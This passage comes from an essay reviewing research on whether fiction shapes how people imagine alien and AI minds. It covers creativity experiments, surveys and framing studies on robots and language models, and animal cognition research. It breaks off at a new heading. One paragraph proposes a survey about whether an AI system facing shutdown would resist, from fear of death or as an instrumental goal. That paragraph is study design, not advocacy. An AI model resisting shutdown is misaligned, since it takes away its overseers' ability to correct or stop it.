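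Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the task online with 81 people, who drew in two seven-minute sessions. People who saw the examples before the first session copied more from them but also received higher creativity ratings, averaging 4.10 out of 7 compared with 3.71 for people who saw none. Those who saw the examples before both sessions averaged 4.22. People who saw them only before the second session copied more but were not rated more creative. The raters did not know who had seen examples, so they may sometimes have mistaken a borrowed idea for an original one.

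*Constraining or Constructive?* (George, Wiley and colleagues, 2019) reported similar results for the toy task. People borrowed features from the example toys, but raters judged their ideas more novel than those of people who had seen no examples, even when participants were told to be different.

So examples seem to change which familiar things people draw on, without necessarily making their ideas more conventional. Fiction could therefore make the minds people imagine either more or less conventional. Someone who has seen many aliens that are essentially human may invent another, while a reader of Lem could become more likely to imagine a mind that nobody can understand.

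A film's influence would also have to last much longer than 23 minutes. The longest delay in these studies comes from an experiment on ordinary ideas, which Marsh and colleagues summarise. Small groups suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to think of suggestions that nobody had made before, and about 20% of them repeated ideas from the first session. The same people could usually identify the source of an old idea when asked directly, so they had the knowledge to avoid copying but didn't use it while inventing.

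### Hostile creatures and intelligent ones

A creature's legs and tail don't show what it wants. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, came closer to studying motives by using examples that looked dangerous. Each of the three creatures had fangs, spikes and a weapon, along with a harmless caption. The experimenters told students not to copy any part of the creatures.

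Students still copied the examples, using on average 9% of the three dangerous features, compared with 1% among students who saw no examples. They also added threatening features that none of the examples had (horns, claws, and armour or shells) at a rate of 12%, compared with 3%. They had apparently picked up the general idea of hostility and found their own ways to express it. Few seem to have noticed, since only four of the 142 students who saw the hostile creatures across three experiments mentioned hostility and could name even one of the shared features.

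In the second experiment, some students rearranged jumbled words into mildly aggressive sentences, such as "Smash the rusty lock", instead of looking at example creatures. Twelve minutes later, they too drew more dangerous aliens than students who had worked on neutral sentences. This result deserves less trust than the one with example creatures, because other laboratories have failed to reproduce several famous experiments in which a few words supposedly changed people's later behaviour, including one in which words about old age made students walk more slowly.

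In the third experiment, after the aggressive sentences, some students saw harmless example creatures and others saw the hostile ones. Those who saw the harmless creatures gave their own aliens far fewer threatening features. If this holds more widely, showing people a different kind of alien may counter the bias better than warning them about the usual kind.

Marsh and colleagues could not tell whether their students had come to believe that aliens are hostile or were merely thinking about hostility. A creature's body is also an uncertain guide to its values, since armoured animals such as tortoises can be harmless.

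They also mention a finding of Ward's that bears more directly on AI. When Ward asked students to draw an intelligent creature, they tended to give it a human shape, clothes and possessions, and did so much more often than students who had heard nothing about intelligence. They had no example to copy, only the word "intelligent", which they took to mean something like us. The wording may be partly responsible here too, because humans are the obvious example of an intelligent animal.

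### Giving minds to shapes and gods

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a box with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it purely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described people, often with a plot in which the large triangle bullies the small one and frightens the circle.

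None of the shapes has a face or a voice, so movement alone can be enough to make people think of motives. This supports the common-cause explanation, because the students supplied human motives without a humanlike character to copy. But Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to look purposeful, so a viewer who saw a chase was arguably right about what the film showed. The students also may not have believed that the triangles had feelings, since calling a triangle a bully is a convenient way to describe its movements.

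Justin Barrett and Frank Keil went further in 1996 by comparing what people say they believe about a nonhuman mind, in this case God's, with how they understand stories about it. The students they questioned mostly described a being who knows everything and can attend to any number of things at once. Similar students then read short stories and answered questions about them from memory. In one story, a boy trapped in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere. Many readers remembered God as dealing with the first prayer and then turning to the boy, as a busy person would, although the story had not said so. Readers made fewer of these errors when the researchers first drew their attention to what they themselves believed about God.

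The readers gave God a human's limited attention, so their mistake concerns God's capacities more than God's values. It shows that a person can sincerely describe a mind as nonhuman and still treat it as human while following events. Similarly, someone might correctly explain that a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, then wonder whether it found their own conversation boring.

The form of the stories may partly explain the result, because readers naturally assume that events described one after another also happened one after another. The experiment also can't show whether the humanlike God comes from a general habit of mind or from earlier stories. Long before they read about the boy in the river, most of the students had probably encountered scripture and paintings in which God walks, speaks and gets angry.

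### How much is left for fiction to explain?

In the drawing experiments, students who see no examples show what people draw by default, and comparing them with students who do see examples shows what the examples add. The default explains the creatures' broad plan, including their limbs, senses and symmetry, while the examples affect details such as antennae and, to some extent, how dangerous the creature looks.

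Films could have shaped the default, since every student had already seen aliens on screen. Two things count against this as the main explanation. Real animals have eyes and legs, so students didn't need films to think of them. The default creatures also don't look much like the aliens in films. Hostile aliens are common in films, yet in the first experiment that used dangerous examples, students hardly ever drew fangs, spikes or weapons unless they had just seen some. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for creatures to inhabit an empty planet, which doesn't suggest danger.

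Researchers have also found structured imagination in young children, who have seen fewer films, and in the work of science-fiction writers. The writers are especially relevant because they create the examples, and they start from the same default as everyone else. The two explanations can therefore both be true. A writer imagines a humanlike alien, a viewer remembers it, and the next alien the viewer imagines is a little more like it. In that case, better films might change some of the details people expect, but they would not remove the tendency to start from ourselves.

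The evidence is weaker for minds. Heider and Simmel did not vary what people had watched beforehand, and Barrett and Keil did not compare people who had grown up with different stories about God. No one in the drawing experiments asked students what a real alien would be like, and a person can draw a tail on an imaginary creature without expecting real aliens to have tails.

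## Surveys and experiments: what audiences carry over to real AI

Researchers in communication, robotics and political science have studied people's views of real machines, and their work bears on whether audiences take beliefs about minds from stories and apply them to real AI. Some asked people which films they had watched and what they thought of robots or AI. Others showed people a film, or varied how they described an AI, and measured the effect on people's views.

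### Cultivation theory

Many of the surveys start from cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in 1976. They argued that television repeats the same kinds of people and events so often that viewers come to share its picture of the world, and that the heaviest viewers absorb the most. The effect should be stronger where viewers have little direct experience. Robots seem a good case, because most people have seen far more of them in films than in real life. In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) gives the example of someone who keeps seeing silver, humanlike robots commit violence. That person may come to associate silver, humanlike appearance and violence with one another, and then expect violence from a silver robot that has done nothing threatening.

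Later researchers narrowed the theory to single genres, since fans of science fiction and fans of crime dramas see different worlds on screen. The prediction for AI is still unclear because film AI is the villain only about half the time. Even if every film changed its viewers' minds a little, the effects could cancel out in a survey average.

Surveys also can't easily separate cause from effect. If people who have seen many robot films like robots more, the films may be the cause, but people who already like robots may choose to watch films about them, or an interest in technology may lead to both. Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, such as age and education. Interviewing the same people twice helps, because an attitude formed in September can't have caused someone's viewing the previous March, but an unmeasured interest in technology could still affect both. Assigning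 films at random avoids the problem, but few researchers have done it.

### Robot films and attitudes to robots

For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them an 11-item questionnaire measuring negative attitudes towards robots. Just under half took part at a secret, immersive film screening in London, and the rest answered online.

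People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes toward robots. The correlation was −0.28, which means the number of films seen accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* were each associated with warmer attitudes, but each accounted for less than 2% of the variation. None of the films with threatening robots, including *The Terminator*, had a detectable association with attitudes.

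This is the opposite of what we would expect if films about hostile AI like Skynet made people fear robots, but it is weak evidence that films make people like them. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology. People who dress up for a secret screening are also unlikely to be typical viewers.

### What comes to mind first

For a larger survey, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. By contrast, such stories came up in more than half of Yudkowsky's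 conversations about advanced AI.

Both figures can be right, because Yudkowsky was discussing very powerful future machines, whereas the survey question was about AI in general. Respondents also had a single text box, and many typed only a word or two. The most common answer, given by 554 people, was "robots", which could mean either fictional robots or industrial ones. Another 13% of respondents described AI as dangerous, but only about 1% mentioned both a danger and a work of fiction. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but they were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger or as a source of progress.

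Brewer and colleagues also asked whether people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people with similar backgrounds and the same attitude in March, those who watched science fiction nearly every day were only about 0.06 points more favourable in the autumn than those who rarely watched it. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 points less favourable to about 0.25 points more. The corresponding difference for people who followed technology news was 0.3 points.

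So science fiction had little or no average effect on support for AI during those six months. It might still have influenced respondents earlier, since most had been watching films for decades before the first interview, and a survey of later changes would miss that influence. But frequent viewers were not clearly more or less favourable to AI in March either.

The averages hid some differences. Among people who regularly followed technology news, estimated support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among the fans, those who often talked about technology had an estimated score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible, while the menacing ones were better material for conversation. However, these scores are estimates for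 people at the extremes of the scales, and adding all the combinations of viewing, news and conversation raised the share of variation explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

It is also hard to sort viewers by whether they have seen good or bad machines, because the same film can be classified either way. Riek and colleagues classify *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) as a negative portrayal of robots, but Brewer and colleagues list its robots among the helpful and heroic ones. Viewers may disagree just as much about what the film shows.

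### Remembered robots and a real one

A person's support for AI is weak evidence of what kind of mind they think it has. Banks came closer to measuring this by asking 410 Americans to explain in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. The participants then named up to nine robot characters from books, films, television and games, and rated how good and how sympathetic each one was. After that, they watched a video of Ray, a real humanoid robot that talks about whether it is real, and judged its mental abilities and how much they would trust it.

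Their descriptions were rather mechanical. About 78% referred to performing tasks and 72% to programming, and the typical words included "machine", "device" and "vacuum". None of the 25 most common ideas concerned feelings, revenge or the wish to survive. This is some evidence against the idea that audiences think real robots are like the ones on screen. However, Banks asked what robots are and how they work, which doesn't invite people to say what robots want.

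Neither the number of characters people remembered nor their opinions of those characters predicted which ideas they used. The first result seems to rest on only about 49 people, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result for opinions is more convincing because the ratings explained hardly any of the variation in the descriptions.

Opinions of the characters did correlate weakly with reactions to Ray, and the two shared about 7% of their variation. People who remembered good and sympathetic robots were more likely to credit Ray with emotions, trust it and agree to work with it on a project. In an earlier study of older adults, which Banks partly repeated, those who felt more sympathy for film robots also had more positive attitudes to real ones.

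Banks suggests that stories may shape a feeling about robots that is separate from what people consciously know about them. Similarly, the readers who described God as all-knowing then remembered a God who dealt with one prayer at a time. Someone might call a robot a programmed machine and still warm to it because of WALL-E. But a kind-hearted person may warm to both WALL-E and Ray without one affecting the other, and simply naming favourite characters a few minutes earlier may have put people in a friendlier mood.

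### Watching a whole film

Experiments on other kinds of stories suggest that films may teach people things. Readers of fiction often use facts from a story, including false ones, when they answer general knowledge questions soon afterwards. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports that researchers have also found this effect with fantastic stories, but that it is weaker than with stories set in familiar surroundings. Readers seem to keep some of what they learn about a fantasy world separate from their beliefs about the real one. Films about AI may therefore mislead people less than realistic dramas containing the same errors.

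Appel and colleagues tested the effect of watching a whole science fiction film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview a man building a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing. Afterwards they answered questions about humanlike robots that care for old people, and about 16 days later they answered most of the questions again online.

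Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* reported a clearer idea of what service robots for elderly people do. The difference was 1.00 on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.97 at the second test, a large effect and much more durable than any shown for the example creatures in the drawing experiments. The initial effect is unsurprising, since the students had just watched a feature film about a robot looking after an old man. The questions measured how clear the idea felt to them, with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", so a student could feel well informed even if the film was wrong about robots.

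The film had no detectable overall effect on whether students would use a care robot. Those who watched it were 0.16 of a point more willing than the other group on a five-point scale, and 0.12 more willing at the second test. With so few students, the true effect could have been an increase of about half a point or more, or a decrease of a third of a point.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots felt that the robots fitted better with their lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The estimated indirect effect was 0.30 points. But only the film was randomly assigned, so the later steps have the same problem as the surveys. A student who already liked the idea of care robots might have reported both a clearer understanding and more willingness to use one. Appel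 and colleagues also acknowledge that clearer understanding might put some people off, and that a film about dangerous robots might have had a different result.

*Robot & Frank* would have been a good film for studying beliefs about what robots value. The robot tells Frank that it doesn't care whether anyone erases its memory, whereas film robots commonly fear death. Students in the experiment rated the usefulness of care robots and their own willingness to use one, but not what such a robot would want.

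### Killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the study in Good Authority. They varied whether people read about "killer robots" or autonomous weapons. They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen, asking half the sample before the questions about weapons and the other half after.

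Neither change made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had reported the same about the label after an earlier survey and concluded that people fear such weapons because of what the weapons would do. These results are evidence against the idea that a brief reminder of the Terminator can turn the public against a technology, at least when many people already dislike it.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the questions about films first. That pattern appeared only among the keenest fans. Carpenter and Young randomized the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction suggests that thinking about the films affected the fans' answers. The result applies to a small part of the sample, and their article gives no figure for its size. It also contrasts with Riek's survey, where people who had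 seen more robot films were friendlier to robots, though a person might like robots and still object to arming them.

When asked why they opposed these weapons, people raised moral and tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction. Those objections would apply even if the machine had no motives, so opposing the weapons doesn't show that someone has an inaccurate idea of the machine's mind.

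### Describing AI as a companion

Other researchers have tested framing, the effect of describing the same thing in different ways, without using fiction. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes and gave the same basic account of how the models learn. One then explained how the models produce text, another described the tasks for which they are useful tools, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions.

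Participants rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings, averaging 2.76 compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups:

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
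| Emotional and related, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference of about half a point for cognitive and emotional capacities is modest, but it came from a very short video. It persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The result also held nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities. The machine and tool videos did not change people's beliefs about mental capacities, perhaps partly because most ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale.

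Most of these adults had presumably seen film robots that fall in love or fear death, yet they thought that language models could reason fairly well and had almost no feelings, which is very unlike a human mind. The films had evidently not convinced them that real systems have emotions. Chen and colleagues did not compare film fans with other people, though, so they can't show whether films raised the low ratings a little.

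In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. The experiments used an imaginary assistant named Corion, which makes them slightly more like fiction. In one experiment, participants read either that Corion could act independently or that it could not. The independent Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, then stopped its calculations to read about wind. In another, participants read either that Corion had feelings and enjoyed the breeze or that it could not sense anything.

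Describing Corion as independent raised ratings of its mind by about 28 points out of 100, and describing it as having feelings raised them by about 45. People also inferred capacities they had not read about. Those who learned only that Corion was independent rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than those who learned that it was not. They seem to have assumed that capacities which go together in humans also go together in machines. Much science fiction encourages this assumption, but people could equally get it from knowing humans and animals.

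Pauketat and colleagues then asked participants to rate how harmful robots and AI in general might be. Describing Corion, the invented AI, as independent or as having feelings changed these ratings by about half a point each on a seven-point scale, much less than it changed people's views of Corion itself. The ratings of AI in general are the better measure of what people carry over to real AI, because someone who credits Corion with feelings may only be repeating the description.

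### What AI researchers read

Fiction could also affect AI through the people who build it. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a part: choosing research topics, choosing a career, forming a community, explaining science to the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), Dillon describes science and literature as influencing each other.

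Much of the influence that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe among specialists doesn't require them to confuse fiction with fact. A student may enter the field because of a story and soon learn that real systems are quite different. Appel and colleagues mention similar cases outside AI, including virtual reality researchers who took research questions from cyberpunk novels.

Fictional minds seem most likely to affect researchers' expectations in ethics and in ideas about the future. A researcher who thinks the main danger is a machine like HAL may look for different problems than one who imagines something like the ocean in *Solaris*. Twenty interviews can show that researchers see literature as important in these areas, but not how common its influence is or whether it makes their expectations less accurate. The interviews were also a pilot study, with no comparison group of researchers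 who read little fiction.

### Attitudes in place of values

None of the studies reviewed here asked people how different they expect an AI's final values to be from human ones. Researchers have mostly measured whether people like robots, support AI, would use a machine or think it has certain capacities. Attitudes and acceptance have served as poor proxies for expectations about values. Two people may both want to ban AI, one because she expects it to crave power as a dictator does and the other because he expects it to pursue something no human would care about. They would give Brewer and colleagues the same answer despite their opposite predictions about the machine.

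Fear of AI is ambiguous in the same way. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Some respondents may have been thinking of a hostile machine like Skynet, others of a machine that destroys people by accident, and others of humans who misuse AI.

Ratings of mental capacities come a little closer. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether language models have intentions, and Pauketat and colleagues asked whether Corion could decide its own goals. But a high rating wouldn't show whether participants expect those intentions and goals to be kind, selfish or very strange.

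Researchers could easily ask the missing question by telling people that a company is about to shut down an AI system, then asking what the system will do and why. People who say it will resist because it is afraid to die expect it to have a humanlike final value, while those who say it will resist because it hasn't finished its work see survival as an instrumental goal. Others may expect it not to mind. By asking people this before and after they watched *The Terminator*, *Robot & Frank* or a film without any AI, researchers could measure whether fiction makes the values people expect more human or more alien.

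## Research on animal minds: which abilities and motives recur

Animals whose ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago are the closest thing we have to real aliens. Studying them can help show how often motives such as fear of death or desire for revenge occur in minds that formed separately from ours, which is useful to know before asking whether AI will have them. The findings may or may not apply to AI systems, which are formed by training rather than natural selection.

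A capacity or motive that has evolved several times is a better guess about an unfamiliar mind than one that evolved once. The separate evolution of similar traits in distantly related lineages is called convergent evolution. Birds and bats evolved wings independently, for example, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly rather than a quirk of one family. Similarities between close relatives are weaker evidence. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only several million years ago, so if both species hold grudges, they may have inherited the habit.

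### Memory and planning in jays, apes and cuttlefish

Much of the evidence on abilities comes from corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. The last common ancestor of corvids and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, as Pendleton and Clayton report in *Time in mind* (2026). Psychologists used to think that only humans had episodic memory, the ability to recall a particular past event. An example is remembering the lesson in which you learned that Paris is the capital of France, as opposed to just knowing the fact. Jays can't tell us whether they relive their past, so researchers instead test for "episodic-like" memory, the ability to use what happened on one occasion, where it happened and how long ago.

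In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested California scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. They let the birds hide wax worms, which rot, and peanuts, which keep. Before each search they removed all the food, so the birds couldn't find it by smell. After four hours the jays searched mainly where they had hidden worms. After 124 hours, just over five days, they searched where they had hidden peanuts instead. Other jays, which had only ever found fresh worms, looked for worms after both delays. The first group had evidently learned that worms go bad and combined this with a memory of what they had hidden, where, and when.

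Jays also seem to plan. In a later experiment, eight jays learned that they always got breakfast in one room and never in another. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food they could hide. The birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. They had already eaten and were not hungry, and they had never had a chance to learn that hiding food in the room without breakfast would help them.

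Cuttlefish are a more severe test of convergence, because their ancestors separated from ours over 550 million years ago. They also lack a hippocampus, the brain structure on which episodic memory depends in humans. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, describe an experiment with three stages:

1. They offered each cuttlefish live shrimp and pieces of prawn meat, to find out which it liked better. All but one strongly preferred the shrimp.
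2. They taught the animals that after a first meal, prawn meat became available again in one hour but shrimp only in three.
3. Each day they placed two identical markers in new positions, one for each food. The cuttlefish ate a first meal and then had to choose a marker one hour or three hours later. The right choice was the prawn marker after one hour and the shrimp marker after three.

The experimenters put food in the water only after the cuttlefish had chosen, so it couldn't see or smell the answer. It couldn't rely on habit either, because the markers moved every day. Six young adults and six animals near the end of their two-year lives passed the test, and the old ones reached the required score sooner. In humans and other mammals, this kind of memory usually gets worse with age. Six animals per group is a small sample, and in earlier studies old cuttlefish did forget more than young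 ones over 24 hours. Still, the experiment suggests that cuttlefish have a kind of memory also found in mammals, but that it ages differently.

The evidence for episodic-like memory is less settled in great apes, our closest relatives. Schnell and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found it and a 2020 study of chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas that did not. Apes and corvids are easier to compare on object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In the hardest version of the test, an experimenter hides a treat under a cup, moves the cup behind a screen and leaves the treat there. The animal has to look behind the screen although it never saw the treat move. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that great apes, parrots and several corvids have passed tests at this level.

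Much of this work comes from one network of researchers. Clayton helped run the jay and cuttlefish experiments and co-wrote both 2026 reviews. The designs are careful, but more replications by sceptical outsiders would strengthen the case.

The abilities that recur also don't always occur together. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a review by Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and others, who found that chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows each excel in one area but do poorly in others that psychologists had thought went with it. People who read that the imaginary assistant Corion acted independently assumed that it could also feel. The animal research gives them little reason to think that abilities found together in humans also occur together in other minds.

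### Does similar behaviour show a similar ability?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, accept that distantly related animals have evolved similar behaviour, but deny that this shows the animals have the same general ability. For example, a jay's choices are consistent with a mental record of what happened, where and when, but other explanations may also fit, and after decades of experiments researchers still disagree about what would rule those out.

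Barton and Barrett's main argument is that sensing and moving are part of thinking. Psychologists usually treat an animal's eyes and limbs as separate from its thinking, and adjust their tests so that a beak is no disadvantage compared with a hand. Barton and Barrett think that nothing general remains to be measured after such adjustments. In one of their examples, a human baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place will often keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. A baby who makes this mistake can pass the test if an experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up. These changes should make no difference if babies fail because they have no stable idea of the hidden toy, as psychologists had concluded.

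The octopus is the extreme case. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring for a while. Barton and Barrett object to researchers who acknowledge this and then ask whether octopuses, like humans, understand what others are thinking.

They also complain about the choice of abilities. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether humans resemble crows. Millière and Rathkopf see the same anthropocentrism in judgements of AI. It also affects the evidence for convergence, because scientists who look mostly for human abilities will end up with a humanlike list of shared abilities and may miss others, such as a bat's use of echoes. This bias can explain why the list contains memory and planning rather than something people do badly, but not why cuttlefish pass a memory test that they could have failed.

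Sheryl Coombs and Michael Trestman defend convergence on a larger scale. They argue that vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) separately evolved complex brains along with bodily traits such as sharp eyes, flexible limbs and fast movement. In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (2025), a reply to a commentary by Barton and Barrett, Coombs and Trestman agree that the body is part of cognition. But they note that the combination appeared in three distant lineages and in none of the other 14 they compared, and that this pattern needs explaining however one defines cognition.

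What looks like cooperation can also arise without any choice to cooperate. Some choanoflagellates, which are single-celled organisms, form colonies that draw in more food than one cell could. But each colony consists of one cell's descendants that failed to separate after dividing.

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "cognition" covers. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), part of a dispute about dinosaur intelligence, notes that some scientists count the early processing of sights and smells as cognition while others don't.

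Most of these objections do not undermine the evidence for convergence if "capacity" means only what an animal can do. A cuttlefish can use what it ate earlier to decide where to look for food next, whatever happens inside it. Barton and Barrett's doubts are about its inner workings, and on that question they have the stronger argument, because passing the same test is weak evidence of the same process. An animal can therefore have abilities we recognize but produce them in a way that is alien to us.

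### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

Reading too much into behaviour is an old problem. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him find the trick by accident and get quicker at it over several weeks, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that the dog understood latches.

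The rule protects against anthropomorphism. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists often made the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise humanlike traits that animals really have, which he called "anthropodenial". *Consciousness at sea* (2025) describes a possible case in which animal behaviour researchers long treated animal consciousness as an inadmissible topic, although hardly anyone doubted that humans were conscious.

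De Waal's best argument was that if two closely related species do the same thing in the same circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they do it for the same reason. Otherwise, different mental processes must have evolved in a short time to produce the same behaviour. A humanlike explanation is therefore cautious for a chimpanzee that puts an arm around the loser of a fight, but it can be reckless for an octopus. The octopus lineage separated from ours 550 million years ago, which is plenty of time for a different mental process to evolve.

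### Fairness and empathy

De Waal also took part in an experiment that helped persuade many people that animals share a human motive. In 2003 he and Sarah Brosnan reported that capuchin monkeys would trade a token for a piece of cucumber, but often refused after seeing a neighbour get a grape. Some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal interpreted this as inequity aversion, an objection to receiving less than somebody else. Morgan would have preferred the simpler explanation that the monkeys were disappointed with cucumber when grapes were available.

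Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing the monkey a grape that nobody receives, or by putting the grape in an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) uses the original data from 23 such studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds that an animal would refuse its own food were about 1.7 times as high when better food was on display. But animals were no more likely to refuse when a partner got the better food than when nobody did. The data still allow for a modest effect, since the odds of refusal could be up to about 40% higher with a favoured partner.

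Ritov and colleagues could not get the data from seven eligible studies for their analysis, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They also left out the studies of dogs, which often did report it, because those studies count how many times a dog obeys before it gives up.

More fundamentally, refusing food may be a poor test of fairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018) compares the animal experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A person who rejects an unfair offer makes the players equal, because both get nothing, but a monkey that refuses its cucumber makes the inequality worse, because the neighbour keeps the grape. Ritov and colleagues point out, however, that people in equivalent experiments do react to how their own reward compares with another person's.

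Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, argues that some other species respond badly when a partner does better than they do. Bonobos may be one of them. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos and found that they more often refused to take part when they were worse off. In a second experiment, a machine handed out some of the food to test whether disappointment in the human explained the refusals. It did not, but the results only partly fitted inequity aversion. Refusals were also rare, occurring in 57 of 1,138 trials in the first experiment.

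A monkey can return favours without any idea of an equal share, and the evidence for reciprocity is more consistent than the evidence for fairness, at least in capuchins. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) reports that repeated experiments have confirmed that these monkeys share food with partners who have shared with them, whereas results on inequity vary with small details of the set-up.

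Empathy raises the same difficulty. In a 2011 experiment, rats learned to free a companion from a small cage, and often did so even when chocolate was available. Critics suggested that the rats only wanted company. One team found that rats stopped helping when they couldn't meet the freed rat afterwards, but another team found that they still helped.

Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, argue that researchers should describe a species' empathy by five features rather than ask whether the species has it: how far it registers another's feelings, situation and thoughts, how flexibly it responds, and how well it coordinates with others. A rat might notice another rat's distress and respond to it without understanding what the other rat believes. They find that rodents, apes, canids (the dog family) and corvids (the crow family) each have their own profile. They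 also expect animals with similar profiles to behave similarly in complicated situations, even when they are only distantly related, as canids and corvids are. These profiles describe what animals do more precisely than a single label, but they can't establish whether a rat cares about its companion for the companion's sake.

### Intelligence without much company

Fairness and empathy are useful mainly to animals that live with others. Many cephalopods live mostly alone, sometimes eat one another and die after breeding once. Their large brains are a problem for the popular theory that large brains evolved to keep track of friends and rivals.

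*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those in shallow water and on the seafloor tended to have larger brains, while measures of social life had no clear link to brain size. The researchers had predicted this from a mathematical model in which brains use a lot of energy, so large ones evolve only where learning brings in enough extra food to supply it. In the model, animals can learn from others or by trial and error, and a rich, complicated habitat can make trial and error worthwhile. The researchers don't treat their correlations as proof of cause, and other models might predict the same pattern.

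Pendleton and Clayton draw a similar lesson from cuttlefish, which remember past meals and will wait for better food, some for about 50 seconds and others for more than two minutes. Pendleton and Clayton hesitate to call this convergence with apes and crows, because cuttlefish evolved these abilities without the social pressures those animals faced. But if an ability evolves under different pressures, that is, if anything, better evidence that many kinds of mind will have it. The comparison also suggests that a mind can have these abilities without the social motives that accompany them in humans.

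Octopuses seem to do some things for their own sake. In the 1990s Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating pill bottle. Only two repeatedly squirted water at it so that it drifted away and came back, much as a person bounces a ball. Octopuses in bare tanks may be bored, but squirting the bottle brought no food, so it is reasonable to call it play.

A 2018 experiment by Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen suggests that octopuses may also have some capacity for social behaviour. They placed each octopus in a tank with another octopus in a container at one end and an object at the other. Four animals spent more time near the other octopus after a bath containing MDMA (ecstasy) than they had before. MDMA acts on serotonin, a chemical messenger that octopuses and humans both inherited from a distant ancestor, and Edsinger and Dölen concluded that serotonin's role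 in social behaviour may be equally old. Four animals are too few to establish this, and an octopus might approach another because it is less frightened rather than more affectionate. If the result holds, however, human and octopus minds did not evolve entirely independently, because both use some of the same inherited chemistry.

### Fiction's motives in other animals

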